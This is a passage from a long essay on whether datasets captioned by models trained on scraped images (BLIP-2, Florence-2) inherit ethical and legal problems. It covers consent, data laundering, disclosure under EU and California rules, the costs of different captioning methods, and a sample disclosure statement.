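1. Anyone may look at published pictures and learn from them without asking.
2. A captioner does the same when it learns from published pictures.
3. So its makers wrong nobody by training it without asking.

Even artists disagree about the second premise. All 20 novice artists interviewed for *Confrontation or Acceptance* (2024) thought that AI learned from unauthorised works. Four said it learned much as people do, while eight said it merely imitated.

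Philosophers who want to restrict AI training but not human learning have to find a relevant difference between the two. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, discusses a proposal by James McIntyre that creators might have a broad right over what others learn from their work. A person's freedom of thought would outweigh this right, but a model has no freedom of thought, so the right would still apply to AI training. McIntyre doubts that creators have such a broad right.

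His other proposal compares a website to an art gallery, which may let visitors look at the pictures but forbid photography. A website's owner may likewise admit human readers but refuse crawlers. On this view, the stock agency in *Kneschke v. LAION* has a complaint, because its terms forbade automated downloading. But as Bozenhard points out, the right belongs to the site's owner, and most artists have little power to bargain with a gallery or with Instagram. A photographer whose pictures were on a site that allowed crawlers would have no complaint.

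Bozenhard prefers to distinguish people from models by responsibility. People can give reasons for how they draw on other people's work, and be praised or blamed for it, but a model can't answer for anything it does. One reply is that its developers can answer for it, though Bozenhard worries that this may spread responsibility across too many people. That worry is smaller for BLIP-2, whose named developers published a paper listing the training images. A camera isn't responsible for anything either, so it is also unclear why a tool's lack of responsibility should wrong a photographer.

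*AI Art is Theft* (Goetze 2024) relies more on what developers do to creators. Goetze uses John Locke's account of how labour gives rise to property to argue that developers of image generators steal artists' labour. Goetze also argues that these developers distribute the gains more unfairly than human artists do, ignore consent more systematically, and repeat a colonial pattern of extraction. The argument about distribution is weaker for a captioner, because captions don't replace pictures, but the argument about consent is just as strong. Goetze accepts that many other AI applications would also depend on theft.

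The comparison with human learning does refute the claim that photographers own what the captioner learned from their pictures. Nobody owns the knowledge of what a lighthouse looks like, whether a child or a model learned it. But the comparison doesn't show that a company may copy 129 million images without asking. People learn from a photograph by looking at it, which is usually what the photographer published it for, and each of them learns slowly and mostly for their own use. A company copies the files in bulk for a purpose few photographers foresaw, then distributes the resulting skill to everyone. Scale can matter morally even when each act looks harmless. Many people who don't mind a shopkeeper remembering their faces would object to a network of cameras that recorded everyone's.

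So people can reasonably disagree about whether training BLIP-2 on LAION's pictures wronged some photographers. The arguments for inheritance assume that it did, except for the one about honest labels.

### Benefiting from work taken without permission

Felix Simon, an AI researcher at Oxford, makes the argument from benefit in Fast Company's *Synthetic data is the new AI gold rush*. He says synthetic data usually comes from models that learned from creators' work, often without permission or payment, so those creators "still are owed something". Applied to a captioned dataset, the argument has three premises:

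1. The captioner's makers wrongly used people's work without permission or payment.
2. The dataset's builder gains from that use, because the captioner couldn't have learned to write captions without such work.
3. Someone who gains from a wrong owes something to the people who suffered it.

If all three are true, the builder owes something to the people whose work trained the captioner.

The common reply that running an existing captioner takes nothing new is a good answer to a charge of theft. BLIP-2's makers had already trained it, and a photographer in LAION's lists has the same pictures and income after CommonCatalog as before. But the argument from benefit doesn't depend on any further loss. It depends on the third premise, which philosophers dispute. Daniel Butt, for instance, has argued that even people who benefit involuntarily from an injustice can owe its victims compensation. CommonCatalog's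 builders had more choice, since they picked BLIP-2 knowing what it had been trained on.

Still, whoever took the work owes most of any debt to the people who made it. If a hotel owner never pays the gardeners, guests who enjoy the garden benefit from a wrong, but few people would expect the guests to pay the wages. It might be reasonable, though, to expect a guest who knows about it to speak up for the gardeners or stay elsewhere. A dataset builder who knows how the captioning model was trained is in a similar position.

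The amount the builder would owe is also hard to determine. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), a study of payment for AI-generated music, argues that a payment rule based only on a song's direct value to the model underpays musicians whose work is useful for making synthetic data. But measuring the indirect value requires tracing it from the song to the model, then to the synthetic data and whatever earns money from that data, and errors compound at each stage. The study concludes that this strengthens the case for including fixed fees.

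Even a fee of one cent for each of the 129 million images that trained BLIP-2's connecting network would come to $1.29 million, while the computing time for captioning CommonCatalog would cost a few thousand dollars at typical rental prices. The size of the fee doesn't cancel the debt, but it suggests that BLIP-2's makers and all its users would have to share it.

Simon says that creators may be owed acknowledgement instead of money, or as well as it. A builder can easily name the captioner and its training data, but naming "LAION-400M" credits no individual photographer. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 creative workers about consent, credit and compensation. Naming only the dataset gives such workers hardly any of the three.

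### The data-laundering charge

"Data laundering" has at least three meanings, and CommonCatalog doesn't fit them equally well.

The writer Andy Baio used the phrase "data laundering" in a 2022 blog post about companies that let universities and non-profits collect data and train models, then build commercial products on the results. One of his examples was LAION. BLIP-2 partly fits the pattern, because LAION, a non-profit, compiled the list of images and Salesforce, a company, trained the model on it. CommonCatalog's builders had no part in compiling that list or training BLIP-2, though some of their dataset is open to commercial use.

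Reid Southern, a film concept artist, described a different practice to Fast Company, in which a company could train a model on copyrighted pictures, generate variations of them, delete the originals and call the new training set ethical. CommonCatalog wasn't made this way, because its captions describe Flickr photographs, not the pictures that trained BLIP-2.

*Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) gives "data laundering" a technical meaning. A developer rewrites protected texts while keeping their meaning, trains on the rewritten versions and can then deny having used the originals. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote Wikipedia passages in a lyrical style. A model trained on such rewritten text responds to the originals as it does to texts it never saw, so the usual detection methods become unreliable. The closest parallel among caption datasets is those where a language model rewrites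 alt text into new captions, as in KALE. KALE's builders did this to improve the captions and explained their method, but a developer who wanted to hide the source of its data could use the same technique.

Laundering usually means hiding where something came from, but Gokaslan and colleagues openly reported that BLIP-2 was trained mostly on LAION. The objection that they avoided asking for consent is harder to answer. If developers should ask before training on people's pictures, then using a captioner to get much of the benefit without asking avoids that duty. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that synthetic data is appealing partly because it avoids the unclear legal status of scraping. OpenAI told Fast Company that it creates synthetic data in line with copyright law, which addresses only the legal objection.

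Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, explain what people lose when developers get round consent in this way. They studied facial recognition, where developers use artificial faces partly to avoid collecting photographs of real people. But the artificial faces are still based on real people. Microsoft's FaceSynthetics dataset, for example, derives 100,000 faces from scans of 511 people.

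The FTC has often based its orders to delete models on evidence that a company deceived people about their data. Whitney and Norman argue that if Rite Aid had trained its system on synthetic faces, the FTC would have had to rely on the unfairness of using the system on shoppers. Synthetic data also makes deletion harder to enforce, because the company must have recorded which data led to which model. The people whose data was used lose influence too, because they can't object to a use they can't see.

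*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman et al., 2026) finds the same problem for artists. Opting out has no effect once a model has learned from the work. When that model's output trains a second or third model, nobody can trace the original rightsholders. Developers may no longer need the originals, which weakens the artists' bargaining position. In *‘Clock Is Ticking’ For Creators On AI Content Copyright Claims, Experts Warn* (Salkowitz, 2026), the musician BT warns that artists who don't reach an agreement "may end up with nothing".

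Captioning could weaken photographers' bargaining power, because if every builder can label new pictures with BLIP-2, fewer of them need to license pictures that already have good descriptions. But this doesn't give photographers a say over every caption, since consent covers what others do with one's own work, and a caption in CommonCatalog states facts about someone else's work. Hutiri and colleagues list a proposed file format, ai.txt, that lets a website's owner state whether AI may describe its content. A photographer could use it to refuse descriptions of her own pictures, but not of anyone else's.

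### What an honest label requires

Labeling data "synthetic" can mislead buyers whether or not the captioner's training was wrong. Ed Newton-Rex, founder of the certification body Fairly Trained, told Fast Company that synthetic data is useful but is also partly "copyright laundering". He said people who hear that a model learned from synthetic data will assume no famous singer's album was involved.

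Some buyers take "ethical" or "clean" to mean that nobody in the dataset's lineage used people's work without permission. A dataset captioned with BLIP-2 doesn't meet that description, so the label misleads those buyers even if every licence in the dataset is correct.

A builder who thinks that training on LAION was fair should still accept this duty to disclose. A shop owes its vegetarian customers the truth about gelatine even if its owner sees nothing wrong with eating meat. Some artists act on such information, like the one who gave up Midjourney. Another artist in the survey by Jiang and colleagues stopped using Adobe's tools for fear that a client's work would end up training AI. Every photographer in the survey that PetaPixel covered wanted transparency about training on their images.

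The builder can answer this objection by describing the dataset accurately, for example as "openly licensed photographs with captions from BLIP-2, which learned partly from LAION." The CommonCanvas model card falls short because it leaves out the text encoder's training on LAION. Full disclosure would satisfy the duty to buyers, but it wouldn't satisfy a photographer who wants payment or who would have refused consent.

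### Whether using a captioner encourages scraping

DataEthics.eu's *We are all complicit in digital theft of copyright* blames users as well as developers. It criticizes public bodies and companies for continuing to adopt generative AI even though it is built on other people's work. It argues that using such a model rewards its makers and makes scraping seem normal, so users share responsibility for the scraping that follows.

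A builder who downloads BLIP-2 pays Salesforce nothing, so the reward is small. But researchers gain from citations and downloads, and each new dataset makes it easier for the next team to say that everyone works this way. A builder who pays a commercial service for every caption rewards its developer more directly. If the problem is encouraging scraping, paying a company that still scrapes the web may be worse than using an old open captioner.

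Doctors have long argued about whether anyone may use results from Nazi experiments on prisoners, a far graver case. One argument for using them is that the experiments are over, so using the results can't cause more. That argument doesn't apply to scraping, because developers are still doing it.

A developer who regrets collecting data can withdraw it, but this often has limited effect. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) traced the use of two withdrawn datasets in research. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of celebrities' faces, and DukeMTMC held camera footage of people on Duke University's campus. Their creators withdrew both in 2019 after an investigation raised ethical concerns. The team analysed 946 papers that cited these datasets, a third dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, or derivatives of any of the three.

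| What the team found after withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Still available from two archives | No copy found |
| Derived datasets containing original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories offering models trained on it | 20 | 0 |
| Uses in papers from 2020, in a 20% sample | 54 | 73 |

The two counts in the last row suggest several hundred uses in one year after the withdrawal, mostly through derived datasets and models. Peng and colleagues regard their figures as minimums because they couldn't find every derivative.

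They think unclear messages contributed to this. Microsoft told a reporter that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over", which gave nobody a reason to stop using copies. Licences also had little effect. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but just 3 of 21 repositories with models trained on it stated the same limit. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) later found only four projects still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, but it used a different search method, so the apparent fall may not be real.

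Similarly, BLIP-2 remained available and in use after LAION withdrew LAION-400M. The captions in CommonCatalog are a step further from the withdrawn dataset than anything Peng and colleagues counted, because they accompany none of the original images. Their study shows that withdrawing a dataset often doesn't stop downstream use, so builders who object to a captioner's training data have to act on that objection themselves. It doesn't show that using derived models leads anyone to collect more data. That part of the complicity argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

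### How far a rule about lineage would reach

Opponents of inheritance say it would condemn far too much. If a dataset is morally compromised because a model used to build it learned from work used without consent, the same applies whatever that model's role was. According to *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (2022), the creators of ImageNet, CelebA and COCO collected pictures from the internet without regard to copyright or licences, and those datasets trained some of the most influential vision models. A strict rule would therefore exclude many models that filter or encode images, as well as captioners.

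It would even exclude some tools researchers use to expose bad datasets. *Large image datasets* (2020), a critique of how researchers collect images, audited a dataset with ready-made models that guess people's gender, and acknowledged the "moral paradox" in doing so. The search that found child abuse images in LAION-5B also started from a model's safety scores.

Someone who supports a strict rule can accept this result, much as Goetze accepts that many AI applications rest on theft. Under a more moderate rule, the judgment would depend on how much of the dataset a model contributed, what the builder used it for, and whether there was an alternative. Such a rule would excuse the search for abuse images, which had an urgent purpose. It would give less excuse for using BLIP-2, which wrote every synthetic caption in CommonCatalog. So the argument from overreach refutes a rule that treats every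 model in the lineage alike, but it doesn't show that using the captioner was acceptable.

Human labellers are the most extreme example. Anyone paid to describe pictures has spent years looking at magazines and films, nearly all of them protected by copyright, so a rule against learning from protected works would disqualify every labeller. That is a good reason to word the rule in terms of consent, which human labellers have because publishers and studios release their work for people to look at.

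### Who can afford to be strict

Strict rules may also help the largest companies. They can buy picture libraries or already own them, while a university team often has to use what is free. If only licensed captioners are acceptable, the argument goes, open projects will fall behind and a few companies will control the field.

Some critics of scraped data share this concern. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), a harsh audit of LAION-400M, gives LAION credit for releasing it openly, since large organisations had kept datasets of that size to themselves. It adds that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) asks whether one way of repairing image datasets would make them accessible only to those who can afford it.

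Whitney and Norman fear a different concentration of power. When developers replace people's data with synthetic data, the people it represents lose their say and the companies that produce it gain power. As a remedy, they suggest letting the communities concerned create synthetic data about themselves.

Photographers may still have a complaint even though strict rules cost money. If an open project can't afford to license pictures and uses them anyway, the photographers subsidise it without having agreed to. The cost is a better argument for public funding, or for collective licences that let a small team pay one organisation instead of millions of people. About 81% of the writers in the survey that Publishers Weekly covered would welcome a collective arrangement. A few small projects, such as Mitsua and the Common Pile, have already adopted strict rules about their sources.

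Strict consent rules help photographers only if the replacement captioner was trained on images whose photographers consented. The concern about large companies is strongest when builders only switch to another captioner trained on scraped images, because photographers then gain nothing. A volunteer project that replaces BLIP-2 with a commercial service whose training data is secret also becomes dependent on a large company.

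## Choosing a captioning method and declaring it

Several organisations have published rules on captions and other machine-written text, so a dataset builder can adopt one of these. The rules differ on whether a model may write captions at all and, if so, what data it may have been trained on.

### Rules that builders already follow

Fairly Trained certifies generative models and services, so its rules matter to a dataset builder whose customers want certification. Under its *Licensed Model Certification*, a developer may train only on material provided for training under a contract with someone who has the rights to it, material under a suitable open licence, works in the public domain worldwide, or material the developer owns. The same requirements apply to "any models used to generate any synthetic data you use". BLIP-2 and Florence-2 were both trained partly on LAION, so a developer who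 trained a generator on their captions would apparently fail, even if every photograph was licensed.

A company can also have one part of a system certified, but it must tell users which parts lack the certificate. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification*, posted in August 2024, gives the example of an image generator with a main network, a text encoder and an autoencoder. The developers of CommonCanvas could in principle leave OpenCLIP's text encoder uncertified and say so. They couldn't do the same with BLIP-2, because it wrote the main network's training captions and so affects whether that network qualifies.

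The Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text for training language models, leaves out text written by language models. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Common Pile v0.1* that nobody has established whether people may put any licence they like on the output of a model trained on unlicensed data. Two co-authors, Aaron Gokaslan and A. Feder Cooper, also worked on CommonCanvas, which depends on such output.

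Yet the Common Pile includes transcripts of more than 1.1 million YouTube videos, which the team made with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. The distinction is reasonable because a transcript's words come mostly from the speaker, whereas a captioner has to supply the wording itself. The team also chose channels that publish their own openly licensed videos.

The Japanese ELAN MITSUA Project aimed for a stricter standard, using no knowledge from any pretrained model. For *Mitsua Japanese CLIP ViT-B-16*, a model that matches pictures to text, it therefore rejected synthetic captions, aesthetic scores and filtering with OpenAI's CLIP, which it says cause "knowledge leakage of copyrighted works". CommonCatalog's captions would not meet that standard. The project also left out Wikimedia Commons pictures that came from Flickr, where people sometimes upload other people's pictures under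 false licences.

This rule is stricter than it needs to be for copyright, because a caption can contain a copied sentence, while a CLIP filter only selects which pictures to keep. The rule makes more sense for consent, because a project that uses no such filter doesn't benefit from the pictures that trained it. Full consistency is hard, though. For example, Mitsua uses a detector to exclude AI-generated images, and its model card doesn't name the detector or its training data.

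Meyer and colleagues replaced the original descriptions of PD12M's pictures with Florence-2's captions, partly for privacy. They acknowledge that models can memorise personal details, but argue that a model repeats such details less often than they occur in its training data. The relevant comparison is with the descriptions that the captions replaced, and a museum's catalogue entry for a landscape seldom contains private information. The argument is stronger for descriptions that members of the public wrote on Wikimedia Commons or iNaturalist.

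The same team checked PD12M's image addresses against a register of about two billion addresses whose owners have opted out of AI training, and found no matches. Hugging Face had earlier found that 25.4% of the addresses in the three-million-image version of Conceptual Captions were on that register. Florence-2 learned partly from Conceptual Captions, so its training data would probably have failed the same check.

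### "Cleared" often means only the images

In *oboro*, Mizutani, Matano and colleagues (2025) present an image generator for anime studios, built "using only copyright-cleared images for training". They compared six models for captioning about ten million Flickr images and chose Florence-2 because it was fast, recognised anime styles and could produce captions of different lengths. They removed duplicates with a CLIP model and used a pretrained T5 text encoder and the autoencoder from FLUX, another image generator. Their review of rival models lists FLUX's training data as undisclosed.

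The claim about cleared images may well be accurate, but it doesn't cover the captioner or the borrowed components. Mizutani and colleagues wanted cleared data partly because audiences may dislike animation made with AI trained on unlicensed work. Those audiences would probably want to know about Florence-2 too.

The image company Bria is more open about what it doesn't know. In its EU training summary for the generator FIBO, Bria (2026) reports 479 million licensed images and up to 120 billion tokens of captions. The summary excludes the data that other companies used to train the components they supplied, and Bria says it doesn't know what that data was. Bria is less careful in FIBO's model card, where it describes the model as "trained exclusively on licensed data". A buyer should ask who or what wrote the captions, and what data any captioning model was trained on.

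### What ten million captions cost

Running an open captioner is cheap. Captioning CommonCatalog's roughly 67 million photographs took about 1,120 A100 GPU-hours, or 17 per million. Meyer and colleagues ran eight A100s for about 18 days to caption some 29 million images, which comes to about 3,456 GPU-hours, or 119 per million. The higher rate is probably due largely to Florence-2's longer captions. At these rates, ten million images would take between 170 and 1,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $330 to $2,400 if a GPU rents for $2 an hour.

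Dataset builders can save money by selecting images before captioning them. PD12M contains 12.4 million images, and captioning just those would have taken about 1,480 GPU-hours.

Human captioners are far more expensive. If a worker needs 30 seconds per picture and earns $15 an hour, ten million captions take about 83,000 hours and cost $1.25 million before anyone checks them. The builder also needs a contract that transfers or licenses the workers' copyright in their captions. The contract should forbid workers from pasting pictures into a chatbot, which would add captions from an unknown model to the dataset. The builder still has to search the captions for names, because a person who sees Elsa on a lunchbox may write "Elsa" just as BLIP-2 did.

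Museum metadata is free, and people wrote most of it. Mitsua made captions from the open records of four American institutions, including the Smithsonian and the Metropolitan Museum of Art. But a typical record gives a title, maker, date and material, so a generator may not learn from it that the painting shows two boats and a lighthouse. Museum metadata also doesn't help anyone with a collection of Flickr photographs.

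A commercial service may write better captions than an open model and may offer an indemnity, which covers the customer against infringement claims. According to Mayer Brown, providers commonly make the indemnity conditional on limits to how customers modify the outputs. Deleting artists' names from the captions is a sensible precaution against copying, but a builder who does so is modifying the outputs and could lose the indemnity. The provider should confirm in writing that the indemnity covers edited captions and their use for training.

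| Method | Rough cost for ten million images | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions | $1.25 million at the assumed pay and speed | No captioner in the lineage | Cost, and workers who secretly use a model |
| Museum metadata | Little beyond collecting it | Mostly human-written and often CC0 | Says little about what is visible; few photographs have it |
| Captioner trained on cleared data | Mostly the cost of making the captioner | May qualify for certification | Likely to recognise less |
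| Open captioner | $330 to $2,400 for computing | Cheap, and others can repeat the work | Usually learned from scraped or undisclosed data |
| Commercial service | $10,000 at an assumed tenth of a cent per image | Strong captions and perhaps an indemnity | Restrictive terms and undisclosed training data |

### Making a captioner from cleared data

A builder who wants a captioner trained only on cleared data may have to make one. BLIP-2's three-part design offers a recipe.

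Mitsua's model could supply the image encoder. The project first trained the encoder on a million fractals, pictures generated by mathematical formulas, and then trained the full model on about 30 million licensed and public-domain images. The second stage took about 400 hours on H100 GPUs. Comma, a language model trained on the Common Pile, could write the text, although the Whisper transcripts in its training data might be a problem for certification. The network connecting the two could learn from human captions such as those in Localized Narratives, an openly licensed collection from which Mitsua used 642,789 images.

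Mitsua's own tests show the likely loss in quality. The project had its model and three others sort Japanese pictures into categories without training them for the task. The scores are the share of pictures each model sorted correctly.

| Model | Training images | Food | Flowers | Facilities | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsua | Licensed and public domain | 29.7% | 70.7% | 67.6% | 76.9% |
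| rinna | Conceptual 12M, from the web | 23.5% | 51.3% | 61.4% | 62.5% |
| Recruit | Japanese part of LAION-2B-multi | 50.2% | 55.6% | 64.7% | 80.3% |
| Google SigLIP | WebLI, from the web | 77.6% | 92.8% | 69.2% | 76.2% |

Mitsua beat the LAION-trained model on flowers and facilities and narrowly beat Google's model on landmarks, so a model trained on cleared data can still be useful. But Mitsua recognised fewer than a third of the food pictures. The models also differ in design, and the LAION-trained one divides each picture into coarser patches, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the training data.

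None of these models writes captions, but a captioner built on an encoder that confuses dishes would probably describe many meals wrongly. Mitsua's developers say their model isn't suitable where accuracy matters.

### What the EU template requires

Since August 2025, anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models released before then have until August 2027. The duty also applies to providers of open models, but not to people who only publish datasets. Dataset builders still need to understand it, because their customers will ask them for the information the summary requires.

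Mayer Brown considers it unclear whether the summary must identify only a synthetic dataset, the model that generated it, or also that model's training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is clearer about image captions. Its section on synthetic data covers training a model directly on another model's outputs, especially by distillation. It expressly excludes using AI to "clean or enrich data", and gives writing "text descriptions of images" as one example.

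A developer who captions licensed photographs with BLIP-2 to train an image generator therefore doesn't have to report the captions in that section or describe BLIP-2's training data. If the developer uses CommonCatalog instead, the dataset belongs in the section on public datasets. The developer must name and link to it if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of any one type, such as images. A smaller public dataset needs only a general description, which can mention synthetic content.

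When the synthetic-data section does apply, and the generating model is a general-purpose model on the EU market, the developer need only name it and link to its own summary if there is one. For any other generating model, the developer must give information about it, including a general description of its training data, if known, to the extent needed to let rightsholders and others exercise their rights and to stop developers from evading the rest of the template.

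Training one captioner on another's captions, as KALE's team did, is a harder case. The exclusion mentions image descriptions without qualification, but this kind of training is plainly distillation. A provider who does this would be safer filling in the synthetic-data section.

While the Commission was preparing the template, rightsholders and campaign groups asked that summaries also cover the generating model and its "data-cleaning standards", according to a presentation by the AI Office (2025), the Commission body that oversees these models. The final version met that request only in part, and hardly at all for captions. Providers can add details voluntarily, and the template has boxes for comments. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

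### What California requires

California's AB 2013 requires developers who make generative AI available to Californians, even free of charge, to publish twelve items about their training data, listed in *Civil Code section 3111*. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the types of labels in them, whether any of the data is under copyright, whether the developer cleaned or modified it, and whether the developer used synthetic data generation. The list does not include the training data of a model that wrote the labels.

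A developer who trains on CommonCatalog has to answer "yes" on copyright, because a Creative Commons licence such as CC BY leaves the photographer's copyright in place. The answer on synthetic data is less certain. AGORA's copy of the act, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to make artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Captions share few statistical characteristics with photographs, but they resemble the alt text that trained the captioner. A developer can avoid the argument by answering "yes" on synthetic data and naming the captioner.

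The law can also help a builder trace what a closed captioner was trained on, because a model that writes text is generative AI and its developer must publish a summary of its training data. The summary is unlikely to be detailed. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's as a list of broad sources, such as public material, partnerships and synthetic data.

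xAI is trying to stop California from enforcing the law against it. The company argues that the duty compels speech and exposes trade secrets, while the state says the summaries are factual information about a product. A federal judge refused to block enforcement in March 2026. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty remains in force.

### What buyers want sellers to promise

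Buyers can ask for more than either law requires. Mayer Brown suggests that the seller of an AI business make seven promises about its synthetic data:

1. It has the rights it needs to use the data as it does now and plans to.
2. It has complied with the terms of any outside model that generated the data.
3. It had a lawful basis for the source data of any generating model that it trained, fine-tuned or controlled.
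4. It has taken reasonable care to check the terms and available provenance of outside models, and has found nothing that would seriously impair its use of the data.
5. It has tested the data's quality and found no serious defect.
6. It has received no written claim or official inquiry about the data.
7. It has taken reasonable steps to keep the data secret.

A builder who ran Florence-2 unchanged can make the fourth promise after a careful trace, because it concerns what the builder checked and found. The third promise is much harder to make. It would become relevant if the builder fine-tuned the captioner, and the builder would then have to answer at least for the pictures and text used in the fine-tuning.

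The seventh makes no sense for a dataset that anyone can download. The first is broad enough to cause trouble if a court later rules against the captioner's makers, so a cautious seller would limit it to rights in the photographs and to problems the seller knows about.

Mayer Brown also recommends that the seller promise not to switch to a materially different method of generating data between signing and completing the sale without the buyer's consent. Replacing all the captions during that period could break the promise, even if the new captioner had a better lineage.

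### A worked decision

Suppose a small company in Lisbon has ten million CC0 and CC BY photographs. It has checked the licences, but the photographs come with no usable text. It wants to caption them and sell the collection to developers of image generators.

If a company's main aim is the lowest legal risk, human captions are the best choice, but this company can't spend $1.25 million on them, so it runs Florence-2 on its own machines. Microsoft released that model under the permissive MIT licence, whereas Meta released OPT, the language model in CommonCatalog's version of BLIP-2, for non-commercial research. The company avoids commercial captioning services because many of them also sell image generators, and a ban on using their captions to train competing models could make the captions useless to its customers.

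The project uses Florence-2's short-caption setting, which leaves less room for a memorised sentence, and gives the model no text from the web. It then searches the captions for copied alt text, names, and guesses about people's health or religion. When the work is finished, it deletes the model's weights but keeps a record of the exact version used. Deleting the weights ends their storage but doesn't undo any copying that a German court might find.

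If customers want Fairly Trained's certificate, Florence-2 is probably unusable. Before spending anything, the company asks Fairly Trained whether captions count as synthetic data and whether it would accept Mitsua's encoder and a particular language model. If the answers are favourable, the company pays people to caption 200,000 of its photographs, which costs about $25,000 at the earlier rates. It trains a captioner on those captions and Localized Narratives, then uses the captioner on the other 9.8 million photographs. Because such a captioner may be weak on food, people check a larger share of its captions.

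The certificate itself is a minor expense. A customer with revenue under $100,000 pays $150 to apply and $500 a year, and one with revenue over $10 million pays $500 to apply and $6,000 a year.

If the company wants the best captions, it tries several current models on 2,000 photographs. People who don't know which model wrote each caption mark errors, invented details and missing objects. The company then captions the full collection with the best two, since a mix of captioners can help a generator follow varied prompts. It includes a commercial service only if the provider agrees in writing that customers may train image generators on the captions. Newer captioners name people and transcribe text more often, so the searches afterwards take longer.

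The company can serve customers with different aims by keeping each method's captions in a separate file, linked to the photographs by identifier. A customer who needs certification can then download only the human captions and those from the cleared captioner. This works only if the company never uses Florence-2's captions to train the cleared captioner or to correct or rank its captions. If its budget is small, the company should start with Florence-2 and make the cleared file once customers have agreed to pay for it.

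Its disclosure statement for the Florence-2 file might read as follows, with invented dates and results:

> This dataset contains ten million photographs under CC0 or CC BY licences, each with its licence and, where known, the photographer's name. Florence-2-large, a Microsoft model, wrote the captions between 2 and 8 November 2026. We ran it on our own machines with the short-caption setting and gave it only the photographs. An accompanying file records the exact version and settings. Florence-2's developers say they used 126 million images from ImageNet-22k, Objects365, Open Images, Conceptual Captions and a filtered part of LAION. Many of those images came from the web, and we have no evidence that the photographers consented. Other models wrote many of the training labels, and the developers do not name all of those models. We compared the captions with the alt text in Re-LAION-5B and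 read every match of twelve words or more. We rewrote 412 captions by hand and removed 38,150 names of people and characters, but some copied phrases and names may remain. We release any rights we hold in the captions under CC0, but we cannot license rights that belong to others. As of 1 December 2026, we have received no claims about this dataset and know of no court ruling on Florence-2's training. We ask users not to describe this dataset as fully licensed or consent-based. Anyone who finds a copied caption or wants us to remove a photograph of them can write to the address below. We list every correction in the change log.

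A developer can link to this statement from an EU summary or use it to answer California's questions, and has to update it whenever it changes captioners or learns of a ruling. PD12M's platform hides any picture a user flags until someone reviews it, and keeps a separate change log for every item. The developer could do the same for individual captions, so that a complaint about one caption doesn't remove a properly licensed photograph.
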